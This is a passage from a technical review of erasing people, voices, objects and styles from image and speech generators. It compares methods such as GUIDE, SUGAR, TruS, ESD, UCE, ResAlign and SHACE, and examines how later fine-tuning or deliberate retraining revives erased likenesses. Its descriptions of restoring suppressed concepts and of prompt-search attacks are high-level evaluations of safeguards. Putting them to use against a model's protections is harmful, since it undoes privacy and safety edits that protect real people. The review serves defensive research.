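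Tests of PIU give better evidence for a general effect of distance. With anchors at a similarity of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the target's remaining similarity was 0.29, 0.39 and 0.46. More distant anchors therefore erase the person better, although Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues preferred 0.2 to 0.1 because it changed other people's pictures less. PIU has the word "proximity" in its name, but its anchors are further from the target than Tok's least similar ones, so the two studies agree on this point more than their titles suggest.

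PIU and Tok disagree about whether PIU's attention edit works. Tok tried to reproduce it from the published settings and couldn't find a usable balance between erasing the target and preserving everyone else. The official code wasn't available at the time, and Tok says the fault may lie in the reproduction or in details missing from the paper. PIU also seems sensitive to its settings. Raising the preservation weight from 10 to 20 lowered the selectivity score from 90.1 to 27.2. In the test of different anchors, which used half as many embeddings per training step and a larger group of targets, the usual anchor distance scored only 46.57. Tok's test may also have been harder, because half of the retained people were close neighbours of the target.

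Both methods redirect the target to another real person, the anchor, who may not want to be depicted. In Tok's best setting, 710 of 720 attempts produced a recognisable picture of the anchor, so anyone trying to misuse the target's photograph would nearly always get a picture of the anchor instead. Tok recommends using invented faces or people who have given consent. The adapter, like steering code, is also easy to leave out of a published model.

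### A separate replacement for each person

Invented replacements are already standard in work on EG3D, a generative adversarial network (GAN) for faces. A GAN produces a picture from a latent code in one pass instead of removing noise step by step, and EG3D can show the face from different angles. *LEGATO* (2026) explains that a separate network can convert a photograph into a latent code, from which EG3D reconstructs the person.

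Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, introduced GUIDE, which can erase a person using a single photograph. It starts from the person's latent code $w_u$ and the average code $\bar{w}$, and chooses a replacement on the far side of the average:

$$w_t = \bar{w} - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar{w}}{\lVert w_u - \bar{w} \rVert}$$

If the average is (1, 1) and the person is at (4, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. At $d = 5$, the replacement is (1, 1) − (3, 4) = (−2, −3). *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (GUIDE) shows that going past the average gives different people different replacements. GUIDE then trains the generator to draw the replacement's face whenever it receives the original person's code.

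The method works for one person but damages the model when a developer erases many. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) therefore trains a second network to help compute the replacements. This network transforms the difference $w_u - \bar{w}$ before it enters the formula above, so the replacement no longer has to lie directly opposite the original. The training loss favors replacements that keep the face's general structure but that a recognition network classifies as someone else.

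SUGAR also trains on codes close to the original, because another photograph of the same person gives a slightly different code. When Nguyen and colleagues left this step out, traces of the person remained in pictures made from photographs not used in training. *LEGATO* also tests erasure on other photographs of the same person.

The people most at risk of collateral damage have codes close to the target's. SUGAR samples points around each erased code and measures how strongly each of the generator's parameters affects the pictures there. It then adds a penalty on changes to the important ones:

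$$L_{ewc} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i$ is its new value and $F_i$ is its importance. Changing a parameter by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its importance is 4, but only 0.00125 if its importance is 0.01. Training can therefore make most of its changes to parameters that have little effect on neighbouring faces.

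The table gives a face recogniser's similarity scores between faces before and after the edit. The retained people come from FFHQ, the photograph collection used to train EG3D.

| People erased | Erased people, GUIDE | Erased people, SUGAR | Retained people, GUIDE | Retained people, SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
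| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

After 50 erasures with GUIDE, the faces it should have kept resemble the originals no more than strangers would. SUGAR preserves much more of the resemblance, but its scores for retained and erased people also move closer together, falling from 0.57 to 0.36 for retained people and from 0.36 to 0.24 for erased people. Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to 200 people.

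They also asked 60 participants to pick the generated face that showed the same person as an original picture. Participants matched retained people correctly 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. For erased people, most participants found no match with either method. This suggests that erased people aren't noticeably easier to recognise with SUGAR, despite their higher similarity scores.

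Varied replacements may also hide that someone asked to be erased. Nguyen and colleagues found that GUIDE's erased faces form a distinct cluster in the model's internal features, whereas SUGAR's mix with ordinary faces. Someone could use such a cluster to find out who had been erased by testing photographs one by one.

### Teaching a speech model to use a random voice

Text-to-speech models can do the same with voices. Given a text and about three seconds of someone's speech, they read the text aloud in that person's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot synthesis when the speaker was not in the training data.

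Deleting a speaker from the training data does little to stop a model from imitating that speaker. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained the speech model VoiceBox from scratch without ten chosen speakers, and the similarity between those speakers' voices and the model's imitations fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The model had learned to copy voices in general, so it did not need examples of these ten.

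Their own method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, makes use of what VoiceBox does without a recording. Given only a text, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. If $\theta$ is the original model, $y$ the text and $x^f$ a recording of the speaker to erase, the edited model $\theta^-$ should satisfy

$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \theta(y)$$

The original model generates speech from the text alone, and the edited model learns to produce that speech even when it also receives the target's recording. For all other speakers, training continues with VoiceBox's normal objective. The generated voice varies because altering the target's voice the same way every time would be easier to undo. If the model always raised the target's pitch, for example, a user could lower it again.

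The table compares this method with retraining and with an older approach that pushes the model's output for the erased speakers as far as possible from the original. The word error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

| Method | Similarity for erased speakers | Similarity for other speakers | Word error rate for erased speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
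| Retraining without the speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushing away from the original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The older approach lowers similarity mostly by producing noise. Teacher-Guided Unlearning produces clear speech, and its similarity of 0.169 is about the same as between recordings of two different people. Human listeners' average similarity rating also fell from 4.44 to 1.28 for erased speakers and stayed high for others.

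The method also worked for a speaker whose voice was not in the training data: similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. This result is the most relevant to private individuals, though it covers only one person. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one voice could also stop the model from working for people who sound similar.

### Steering the voice without training

Training a model for every opt-out request takes a lot of compute. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) proposes steering the model's activations instead. Its method, TruS, works on F5-TTS, a diffusion transformer for speech, and needs one recording of the person who opts out.

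TruS first averages the model's internal vectors for 30 other speakers. At each layer and generation step, it subtracts this average from the target speaker's vector to get a direction. It then subtracts 1.2 times the vector's component along that direction, much as CASteer does for images. TruS steers only in layers and steps where the target differs clearly from the average speaker, because steering every layer made the words less accurate.

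Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for speakers outside it. For the speakers outside it, the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. In a separate test on emotional speech, a score for how well the emotion matched the recording barely changed, from 0.732 to 0.723.

These reductions are much smaller than those on VoiceBox. But when Lee and colleagues applied Teacher-Guided Unlearning to F5-TTS, it did slightly worse than TruS, with a similarity of 0.510 after 430 hours of training. It also reduced the similarity for other speakers from 0.678 to 0.549. The difference from the VoiceBox results may come from the model, the training data or the voice recogniser, all of which differed. The figure of 0.169 may not hold for other speech models.

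TruS steers only for people on the opt-out list, so it leaves other speakers' voices unchanged. The software therefore has to recognise when a recording belongs to someone on the list, and this recognition can fail badly. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple filter that swaps in another person's recording whenever a voice is too similar to a listed one. With one person on the list, similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the listed person, apparently because the filter had replaced almost every voice. When the researchers told the filter who was speaking, similarity for the others stayed at 0.87.

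### Many voices at once

Lertpetchpun and colleagues edit the weights of StyleTTS2, which uses a diffusion module to produce a vector that describes how the speaker sounds. They train only this module, teaching it to produce a random retained speaker's vector when given the target's recording.

The last column below gives the probability that a random recording from a retained speaker has a higher similarity score than one from an erased speaker. A value of 0.5 means the edit doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

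| Speakers erased | Similarity for erased speakers | Similarity for retained speakers | Probability that the retained speaker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The method works about as well with 15 speakers as with one, but with 100 the separation nearly disappears. An extra loss that pushes the output away from the erased voices raised the probability to 0.95 for one speaker, but with 100 speakers the probability reached only 0.64. The loss also raised the word error rate for the one speaker from 3.00% to 7.86%. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that when many voices are close together, moving away from one erased speaker often means moving towards another.

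Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared each output with the other people on the erased list. With 15 speakers erased, the closest match had an average similarity of 0.91, above the usual threshold of 0.86 for recognising a speaker. They interpret this as identity leakage. But the filter that was given the speaker's exact identity also scored 0.91, even though it imitated only people who were not on the list. The high score may therefore mean that this recogniser gives high similarity scores to many different voices. The experiment included no human listeners who could settle the question.

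## What later training does to a suppressed identity

People and companies that download an image generator often train it further. They may teach it to draw a pet from four photographs, add a house style, or train it on new pictures to improve its quality. An edit that suppresses a person has to keep working after this training, which the person who made the edit doesn't control.

Training a model further on other material may accidentally restore a suppressed person's likeness, which researchers call resurgence. Someone may also restore it by training the model on pictures of that person, which is called relearning. The experiments on both concern edits to a model's weights. Steering might also become less effective after retraining, because a direction calculated for the original model may fit the retrained one less closely.

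### A hundred erased celebrities

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the largest test of resurgence on real people. They erased all 100 celebrities on the standard list from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE. SDD and EraseDiff, like ESD, train the model to ignore the name and draw as if it had no prompt. The remaining two, SalUn and SHS, first look for the parameters that matter most for the target and then train those.

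They then trained each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten celebrities who were not on the erased list, including Amy Winehouse, Jimmy Carter and Kristen Stewart. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the erased people before and after this training.

| Method | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after later training |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
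| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Lu and colleagues had measured 96.48% for the unedited model on the same list, so later training reversed ESD almost completely. SDD and SalUn had never erased these people well. EraseDiff's result is the most worrying. Straight after the edit it matched UCE, with no recognisable pictures, but two thirds of the likenesses returned after later training. A developer who tests a model only on the day of the edit can't tell these two methods apart.

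The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where ESD went from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%.

Much less training can still bring back erased people. After erasing ten celebrities with MACE, Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of pictures and training steps, and found that increasing either brought the erased people back more often. The detector recognised them 16% of the time after training on 50 pictures for the full 1,000 steps, and 12% of the time after training on all 250 pictures for only 20 steps.

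ESD became more fragile as the number of erased people grew. For the other six methods, resurgence was about as strong with a few people erased as with many.

The new training material was fairly closely related to the erased people, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as seemingly unrelated. It consisted of celebrity portraits with captions like "A portrait of [name]" and "[name] in an official photo", the same sentences used in the test. Training on these portraits reinforces the link between famous names and faces, and the effect may extend to the erased names.

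Their test on objects supports the same conclusion. They erased cars, ships and birds, then trained on about 40 pictures of things like roses, bees and lobsters. ESD failed again, with its figure rising from 19.2% to 99.0%, while MACE's went from 4.5% to 3.3%. So MACE withstood training on a handful of loosely related objects but not on 250 portraits. Training on landscapes or pets might do less to revive an erased actor, but these experiments only used new material of the same broad kind as the target.

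An erased concept can also reappear in response to a prompt that doesn't mention it. After MACE erased cars and the model was trained further, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" sometimes produced a car. For each of the seven methods, this kind of error occurred in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts, and for three of them it never occurred. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured it only for objects. The equivalent for people would be a prompt for one actor that produces the face of another who had asked to be left out.

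This makes it harder to say who is responsible for a restored likeness. The developer published a model that passed its tests, and the user who later trained it on other portraits may not know that it ever suppressed anyone, or that it no longer does. Suriyakumar and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it.

### Why UCE held

Damage to the model doesn't seem to explain why UCE's result stands out. Lu and colleagues found that UCE quickly damages a model's ability to draw other celebrities once a developer erases more than ten, and a model that can't draw anyone will also score near zero for the erased people. But UCE's erasures held just as well after erasing five or ten people, when there should be much less damage. In those tests the detector recognised the targets in at most 0.4% of pictures, whether the later training changed the whole network or only its cross-attention layers.

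Suriyakumar and colleagues offer two reasons. First, UCE maps the name itself directly to its anchor, such as "a person", whereas MACE's formula redirects only the words around the name and handles the name through fine-tuning, which later fine-tuning can undo. Second, UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, where a concept tied closely to a word, like a celebrity's name, is easiest to intercept.

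The second reason can't be sufficient, because ESD also changed only the cross-attention layers in their main experiment, yet later training reversed one of the two edits and not the other. When they let ESD change all the parameters, resurgence fell only slightly.

The remaining possible explanation is that UCE and ESD change the model in different ways. If UCE works perfectly, "Jennifer Aniston" produces the same keys and values as "a person". The rest of the network then receives the same input for both, so training it cannot restore the distinction. With ESD, the name produces an unusual response that is still specific to that name, so later training can reconnect that response to the face. This difference would account for the gap, although nobody has tested it directly.

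UCE needs a concept that depends on particular words. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used it against violence, hate and other unsafe content, a classifier still flagged 64.9% of the pictures straight after the edit. Further training raised this only to 67.0%, because the edit had erased little that could return.

### A simple model of resurgence

To see why later training should restore anything at all, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a diffusion model simple enough for a proof. It predicts the noise in a picture by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix, $W$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, and a successful edit means that $W$ produces no output along them. Later training then pushes $W$ along another set of directions, $\mathcal{S}$. The part of that push that falls within the erased directions satisfies

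$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\,\nabla_W L_t \rVert \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part along $\mathcal{C}$, $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Suppose the concept occupies the direction (1, 0) and the new training pushes along (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.6² = 0.36. At a noise share of 0.25, the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so training on something quite different still pushes the weights back into the erased direction. A second result is that the same push moves the weights further if the new pictures vary little along that direction. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from this that any overlap brings some of the concept back.

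The formula supports a weaker claim than that. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between any training direction and the erased concept, so if even one direction is at right angles to the concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Training on real pictures involves many directions, and some will surely be unrelated to the erased person.

One step in the proof also makes overlap look less important. It shows that the push along any erased direction has a strength of exactly $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, before the factor of 2, regardless of what the new pictures show. The edited model predicts no noise along the erased directions, but every noisy picture has some there, so training on any pictures will start to correct that error.

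What the correction restores depends on the new pictures. If they contain nothing along an erased direction, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it, so the concept stays gone even though the weights have changed. The linear model therefore gives a good reason to expect edits to be unstable, but it doesn't predict whose face will return. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the analysis extends to real, nonlinear generators.

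UCE might also last because it makes the model draw an unspecified person, which the model already does well, so later training may have little to correct. ESD, by contrast, deliberately trains the model to make wrong predictions for the target, and ordinary training corrects such errors.

### Three celebrities, one at a time

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) ran a second test on real people in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They erased one person at a time and then trained the model in ten stages, each with 50 pictures of a different subject. The stages began with the subjects closest in meaning to the erased target and ended with nearly random ones. When the target was golf balls, for example, the subjects ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. They generated the pictures with a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and took care to keep the target out of them.

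The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the person, before and after all ten stages. The figures come from the detailed results of *The Illusion of Unlearning*.

| | Original model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 33% | 4% → 24% |
| Angelina Jolie | 92% | 8% → 52% | 28% → 32% | 34% → 36% |
| Lionel Messi | 71% | 8% → 55% | 28% → 38% | 24% → 36% |

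ESD failed for all three people. Messi was back after three stages, Pitt after eight and Jolie after ten.

George and colleagues count MACE and UCE as resistant, but their rule is generous. A person counts as revived only if the classifier recognises them in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. MACE and UCE never met the second condition. By the classifier alone, Brad Pitt went from almost absent to recognisable in a quarter of the pictures with UCE and a third with MACE. The increases were smaller for Jolie and Messi, partly because both methods had already left them recognisable in about a quarter to a third of pictures.

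UCE was still the most stable of the three methods, but 24% is far above the 0.4% that Suriyakumar and colleagues found, so a developer can't assume it is immune to later training.

### Golf balls and Van Gogh

In some tests, ESD's erasure lasts much longer. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) applied the same ten-stage procedure and two-part rule to one object and one artistic style. It compared ESD-x, which changes the cross-attention layers, with ESD-u, which changes the other layers. It also tested Receler, which adds small adapters and trains them against prompts designed to bring the target back.

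| Method and target | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after later training | Stage of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, golf ball | about 5% | 75.0% | 1 |
| ESD-x, golf ball | about 5% | 55.0% | 4 |
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | about 5% | 71.4% | 6 |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | about 5% | 19% | none |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 11% | 24% | none |
| Receler, golf ball | about 5% | 20% | none |

After ESD-u, 50 training pictures were enough to bring golf balls back. After ESD-x, Van Gogh's style never passed the 30% mark.

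Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of ESD to where each makes its edits. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edits, so it can reverse the edit directly. ESD-x breaks the link between words and picture, and they argue that restoring this link takes more specific training. They also think a style is harder to revive than an object because a style depends on many parts of the network at once, while an object depends on fewer parameters, so less has to change before it reappears.

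ESD failed almost completely on the 100 celebrities, despite editing the cross-attention layers. ESD-x also failed to keep the golf ball suppressed, so the Van Gogh result is the exception. A face has a definite shape, so it is probably closer to a golf ball than to a style. Zarei and colleagues found that FLUX.1 depends on relatively few blocks to draw celebrities, which also fits if few blocks means that less has to change.

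The number of targets also differs, but this can't be the main reason, because George and colleagues erased one person at a time and ESD still failed. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 people, and ESD is the only method that gets worse as the number of targets grows.

The training material probably matters more. Training on 250 celebrity portraits, captioned with the same sentences used in the test, is more likely to bring back famous faces than training on pictures of golf clubs and yoga mats is to bring back golf balls. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the portraits, training on them would also have pulled the edited model back towards its original output.

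The cut-off in the two-part rule also means that a rise from 5% to 19% doesn't count as a revival, even though the classifier again labels almost one picture in five as a Van Gogh. An actor who had asked to be erased would be unlikely to accept that rate.

Some of the disagreement comes from how each group applied the methods. In George and colleagues' study, 1% of golf balls were recognised after UCE erased them, and 11% after all ten stages. In Aladawi and colleagues' study, UCE left golf balls recognisable in 80% of pictures before any further training. The reverse happened with Van Gogh, where UCE left 31% recognisable in George and colleagues' study and 11% in Aladawi and colleagues'. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings caused the differences. A ranking of methods from one study may not hold in another.

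### Planning the edit around future training

Most erasure methods look only at the model as it is when the edit ends. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, argue that this is why later training undoes them: the edited weights are safe, but weights very close to them are not. Their method, ResAlign, simulates later training while it makes the edit and penalises whatever comes back. It minimises

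$$L_{harm}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{harm}(\theta_{FT}) - L_{harm}(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ are the edited weights and $\theta_{FT}$ are the weights after simulated training. $L_{harm}$ is low when the model is bad at drawing the unwanted content, $R$ keeps other pictures close to the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The bracket measures how much of the unwanted ability returns.

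Suppose one edit has an $L_{harm}$ of −0.9, which rises to −0.4 after simulated training. Another starts at −0.8 and rises only to −0.7. If $\beta = 1$ and we leave out $R$, which is the same for both, the first edit scores −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4 and the second scores −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7. ResAlign selects the second because it has the lower score, even though it erases a little less at first.

The difficulty lies in working out how a small change to the edit would alter the outcome of training that takes hundreds of steps. Following every step would take far too much memory. Li, Gu and colleagues instead treat the trained weights as the solution of a single problem:

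$$\theta_{FT} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{FT}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards good performance on the new training data. The second keeps the solution near the starting point, because users seldom train a finished model for long. This construction is a Moreau envelope.

An example with one weight shows why this helps. Suppose the loss on the new material is lowest at a weight of 3, so that $L_{FT} = \frac{1}{2}(\theta'-3)^2$, and $\gamma = 1$. The solution then lies halfway between 3 and the starting weight. Starting at 1 gives a final weight of 2, and starting at 0 gives 1.5, so moving the start by 1 moves the result by 0.5. The software can calculate this effect without retracing any training steps. ResAlign repeats the simulation with different training methods, datasets and settings, so that the edit doesn't depend on guessing exactly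 what a user will do.

Li, Gu and colleagues developed ResAlign to suppress nudity and other unsafe content. Its objective isn't specific to such content, so a developer could replace the unsafe pictures with pictures of a person, but the ResAlign results don't show whether this would work. In a later comparison, *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that after training on pictures of a dog, the share of prompts that produced nudity rose only from 12% to 14% with ResAlign, but from 28% to 54% with UCE.

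*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a simpler defence, which trains the model to memorise something else in place of the erased content. The idea is similar to UCE's anchor. In the paper's tests, this defence withstands the paper's own recovery attack better than earlier methods do.

### Hardening a finished edit

Aladawi and colleagues propose Projected Gradient Unlearning, an extra step for a model that has already been edited. It takes about six minutes. Meta-Unlearning, an alternative that simulates attacks during training much as ResAlign does, takes about two hours and needs a far larger graphics processor.

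The method begins with a few retained concepts that look like the target. For a golf ball these were a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg. The software runs prompts for them through the model, records the vectors that enter each layer, and finds the main directions along which those vectors vary. If the columns of $M$ are these directions, then $P = MM^{T}$ projects onto them. The model then goes through another 100 training steps, with every gradient $G$ changed to

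$$G' = G - GP$$

If a retained vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (1, 0), their dot product is 0.8, so the new gradient is (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48). Its dot product with the retained vector is zero, so the update doesn't change the layer's output for a pearl or an egg. *SPEED* protects neighbours from a formula edit in the same way. For a model edited with ESD, the 100 steps continue ESD's training, which deepens the erasure in directions that the lookalikes don't use.

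The table shows the effect on later training, again with the two-part rule.

| Edit | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | returns at stage 6 (71.4%) | no return (28.6%) |
| ESD-u, golf ball | returns at stage 1 (75.0%) | returns at stage 4 (40.0%) |
| ESD-x, golf ball | returns at stage 4 (55.0%) | returns at stage 4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | no return (24%) | no return (14%) |
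| Receler, golf ball | no return (20%) | no return (25%) |

The Van Gogh result is an improvement, though 28.6% is only just below the cut-off. The method only delays the return for golf balls, and it doesn't delay it for ESD-x.

Aladawi and colleagues' own golf-ball results contradict their claim that hardening guarantees later training can't undo the erasure. The method also gives no reason to expect such a guarantee, because the projection applies only to the 100 hardening steps. A user who trains the published model afterwards uses ordinary gradients, which can go in any direction. The table also compares hardening against no further treatment, so some of the benefit may come from the 100 extra steps of erasure.

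Choosing retained concepts by appearance instead of meaning could be useful for faces. When Aladawi and colleagues chose them by meaning (tennis balls, footballs and basketballs), golf balls returned at stage 2, compared with stage 4 when they chose them by appearance. For an actor, this would mean retaining people with similar faces instead of other actors. The result also depends on how much of the retained concepts' variation the method is set to protect. For Van Gogh, protecting 50% or 70% prevented the style from returning, but with 30% or 90% it came back at stage 8.

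### Leaving some attention heads alone

Li, Xiong and colleagues take a different approach in *Erased but Recoverable*. Their method, SHACE, restricts which attention heads the edit may change.

They first fine-tuned the original model on five harmless subjects, such as a dog and a backpack, using three popular methods: DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, low-rank adapters (LoRA), and Custom Diffusion, which updates a small set of weights. Then they measured how much each head had changed. For every head they found the eight directions that describe most of its output, before and after training, and compared them with

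$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^{T} U_s \rVert_F^2}{r}$$

Here the columns of $U_0$ and $U_s$ are the directions at the start and at a later point $s$, and $r$ is their number. A value of 1 means the head still uses the same directions. If there is a single direction and its dot product with the old one is 0.9, the similarity is 0.81. They also measured how much stronger or weaker the head's output had become, on a scale where doubling and halving count as equal changes. A head scores well only if it stays stable under all three training methods.

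SHACE freezes the 30 most stable cross-attention heads and applies erasure training to everything else. That training uses ESD's objective, with a mixture of prompts and pictures of the target instead of a single name.

Li, Xiong and colleagues reason that later training preserves stable heads and keeps using them, so an edit stored there is likely to be lost. This isn't obvious, because an edit might be expected to survive in a head that later training barely changes. Their evidence is that, in erased models given further training, the stable heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. But those heads might already have been closer before the further training.

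In their main test, they erase guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then train the model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. The figures are attack success rates (ASR), here the share of ordinary prompts for a gun that produce one.

| Method | Before later training | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
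| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without protected heads, SHACE's rate after DreamBooth was 0.34, worse than ESD's 0.24. With them, it stayed at 0.08 or below even after 600 steps. SHACE with protected heads also had a rate of 0.04 after each of two training methods that weren't used to choose the heads. Adding the protected heads to ESD lowered its rate to 0.10. The edited models could still learn new subjects about as well as the original, so SHACE doesn't work by preventing the model from learning new subjects in general.

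So it clearly helps to protect some heads. Whether they have to be the stable ones is much less clear. Li, Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random heads and with the 30 least stable ones. They also ran an attack that searches for prompts that bring guns back:

| Protected heads | Ordinary prompts, before → after DreamBooth | Prompts found by the attack, before → after DreamBooth |
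|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.44 |
| 30 random | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 |

On ordinary prompts, the edit worked whichever 30 heads it used. The rates in that column are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 prompts, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.06 is probably one picture. Under attack, the stable heads worked much better, but most of that advantage was there before the later training on dog pictures. That training added 0.06 to the rate with stable heads, 0.08 with random heads and 0.10 with the least stable. Choosing stable heads seems to help more by making the original edit harder to attack than by making it last longer.

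SHACE's published tests cover guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style. None erased a person and then checked whether their face came back. People appear only as a subject taught in the later training. When that subject was a particular person rather than a dog, the rate for guns was 0.04. Training on a dog is also a milder test than training on 250 celebrity portraits. For Van Gogh's style, UCE did at least as well as SHACE after DreamBooth, at 0.02 against 0.04, so a developer who needs to suppress a name has no evidence yet that SHACE's suppression would last longer than UCE's.

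A developer also has to measure the attention heads again for every new base model. Li, Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting a model after each round of further training. A company can do this with its own versions but not with copies that other people have downloaded.

### Training on the target itself

Defences are harder to maintain when the later training includes the target itself. Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign stays effective even when the training data is contaminated with harmful pictures. But Li, Xiong and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor other weight edits offer a general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the erased concept.

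Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, measured how much of an erased concept returns when someone retrains the model to recover it. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with ESD and with UCE, and then briefly retrained the edited models using two methods. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures. ESD reduced this to 0.5%, and retraining raised it to 47.0% or 76.7%, depending on the retraining method. UCE reduced it to 11.2%, and retraining raised it to 48.8% or 58.3%. So although UCE resists accidental resurgence, it gives little protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model to restore the concept.

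Individual results vary widely around the averages. After UCE, one kind of retraining raised recognition of the tench, a fish, from 0% to only 4.5%, while the other raised it to 29.5%. Recognition of French horns returned to at least 81% with either kind. Liu and Zhang also restored five artistic styles, but tested no people. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Score Relearning* that erased concepts can also return in FLUX.1.

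Liu and Zhang take their results as evidence that the concepts had stayed dormant in the model. That may well be true, but retraining on a concept can also teach it afresh, and some of their figures look like new learning. The CLIP score for Rembrandt's style was 0.186 in the original model, 0.044 after ESD and 0.870 after one kind of retraining. If retraining had only restored the style, the score shouldn't have risen to more than four times its original value, unless it measures something else. To separate the two explanations, one would have to give the same brief training to a model that had never seen the concept and compare how quickly the two models learn it.

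The distinction makes little practical difference to a person who wants their likeness suppressed. DreamBooth works even for people who were never in the training data, so a model that had never learned an actor's face could still learn it from photographs that anyone can find online. Liu and Zhang call it a potential paradox that researchers in the same field develop both ways to erase concepts and ever easier ways to add them.

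## Whether the person is removed or only suppressed

Retraining may teach a model the target from scratch, so other tests leave the edited weights unchanged. They give the model an input other than the target's name, such as an artificial embedding or a half-finished picture, and count how often it depicts the target.

A person's reappearance after an edit meant to remove them is stronger evidence that the model still encodes their face when the tester supplied less information. A model that draws a recognisable actor from a vague hint must encode the actor's face, but a model given a complete portrait may be able to reproduce it without encoding anything about the actor.

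### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways an edit might work. (They are not the group that developed MACE.) In guidance-based avoidance, the target's name no longer steers the model towards the target, but the model could still draw the target if something else steered it there. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the target unlikely. The prompt may still steer the model towards the target, but the model produces something similar instead.

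To tell removal from suppression, they edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. The targets were ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and tench, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol, but none was a person.

Five of the methods are UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. Gradient ascent is the bluntest of the seven. It runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. The Task Vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

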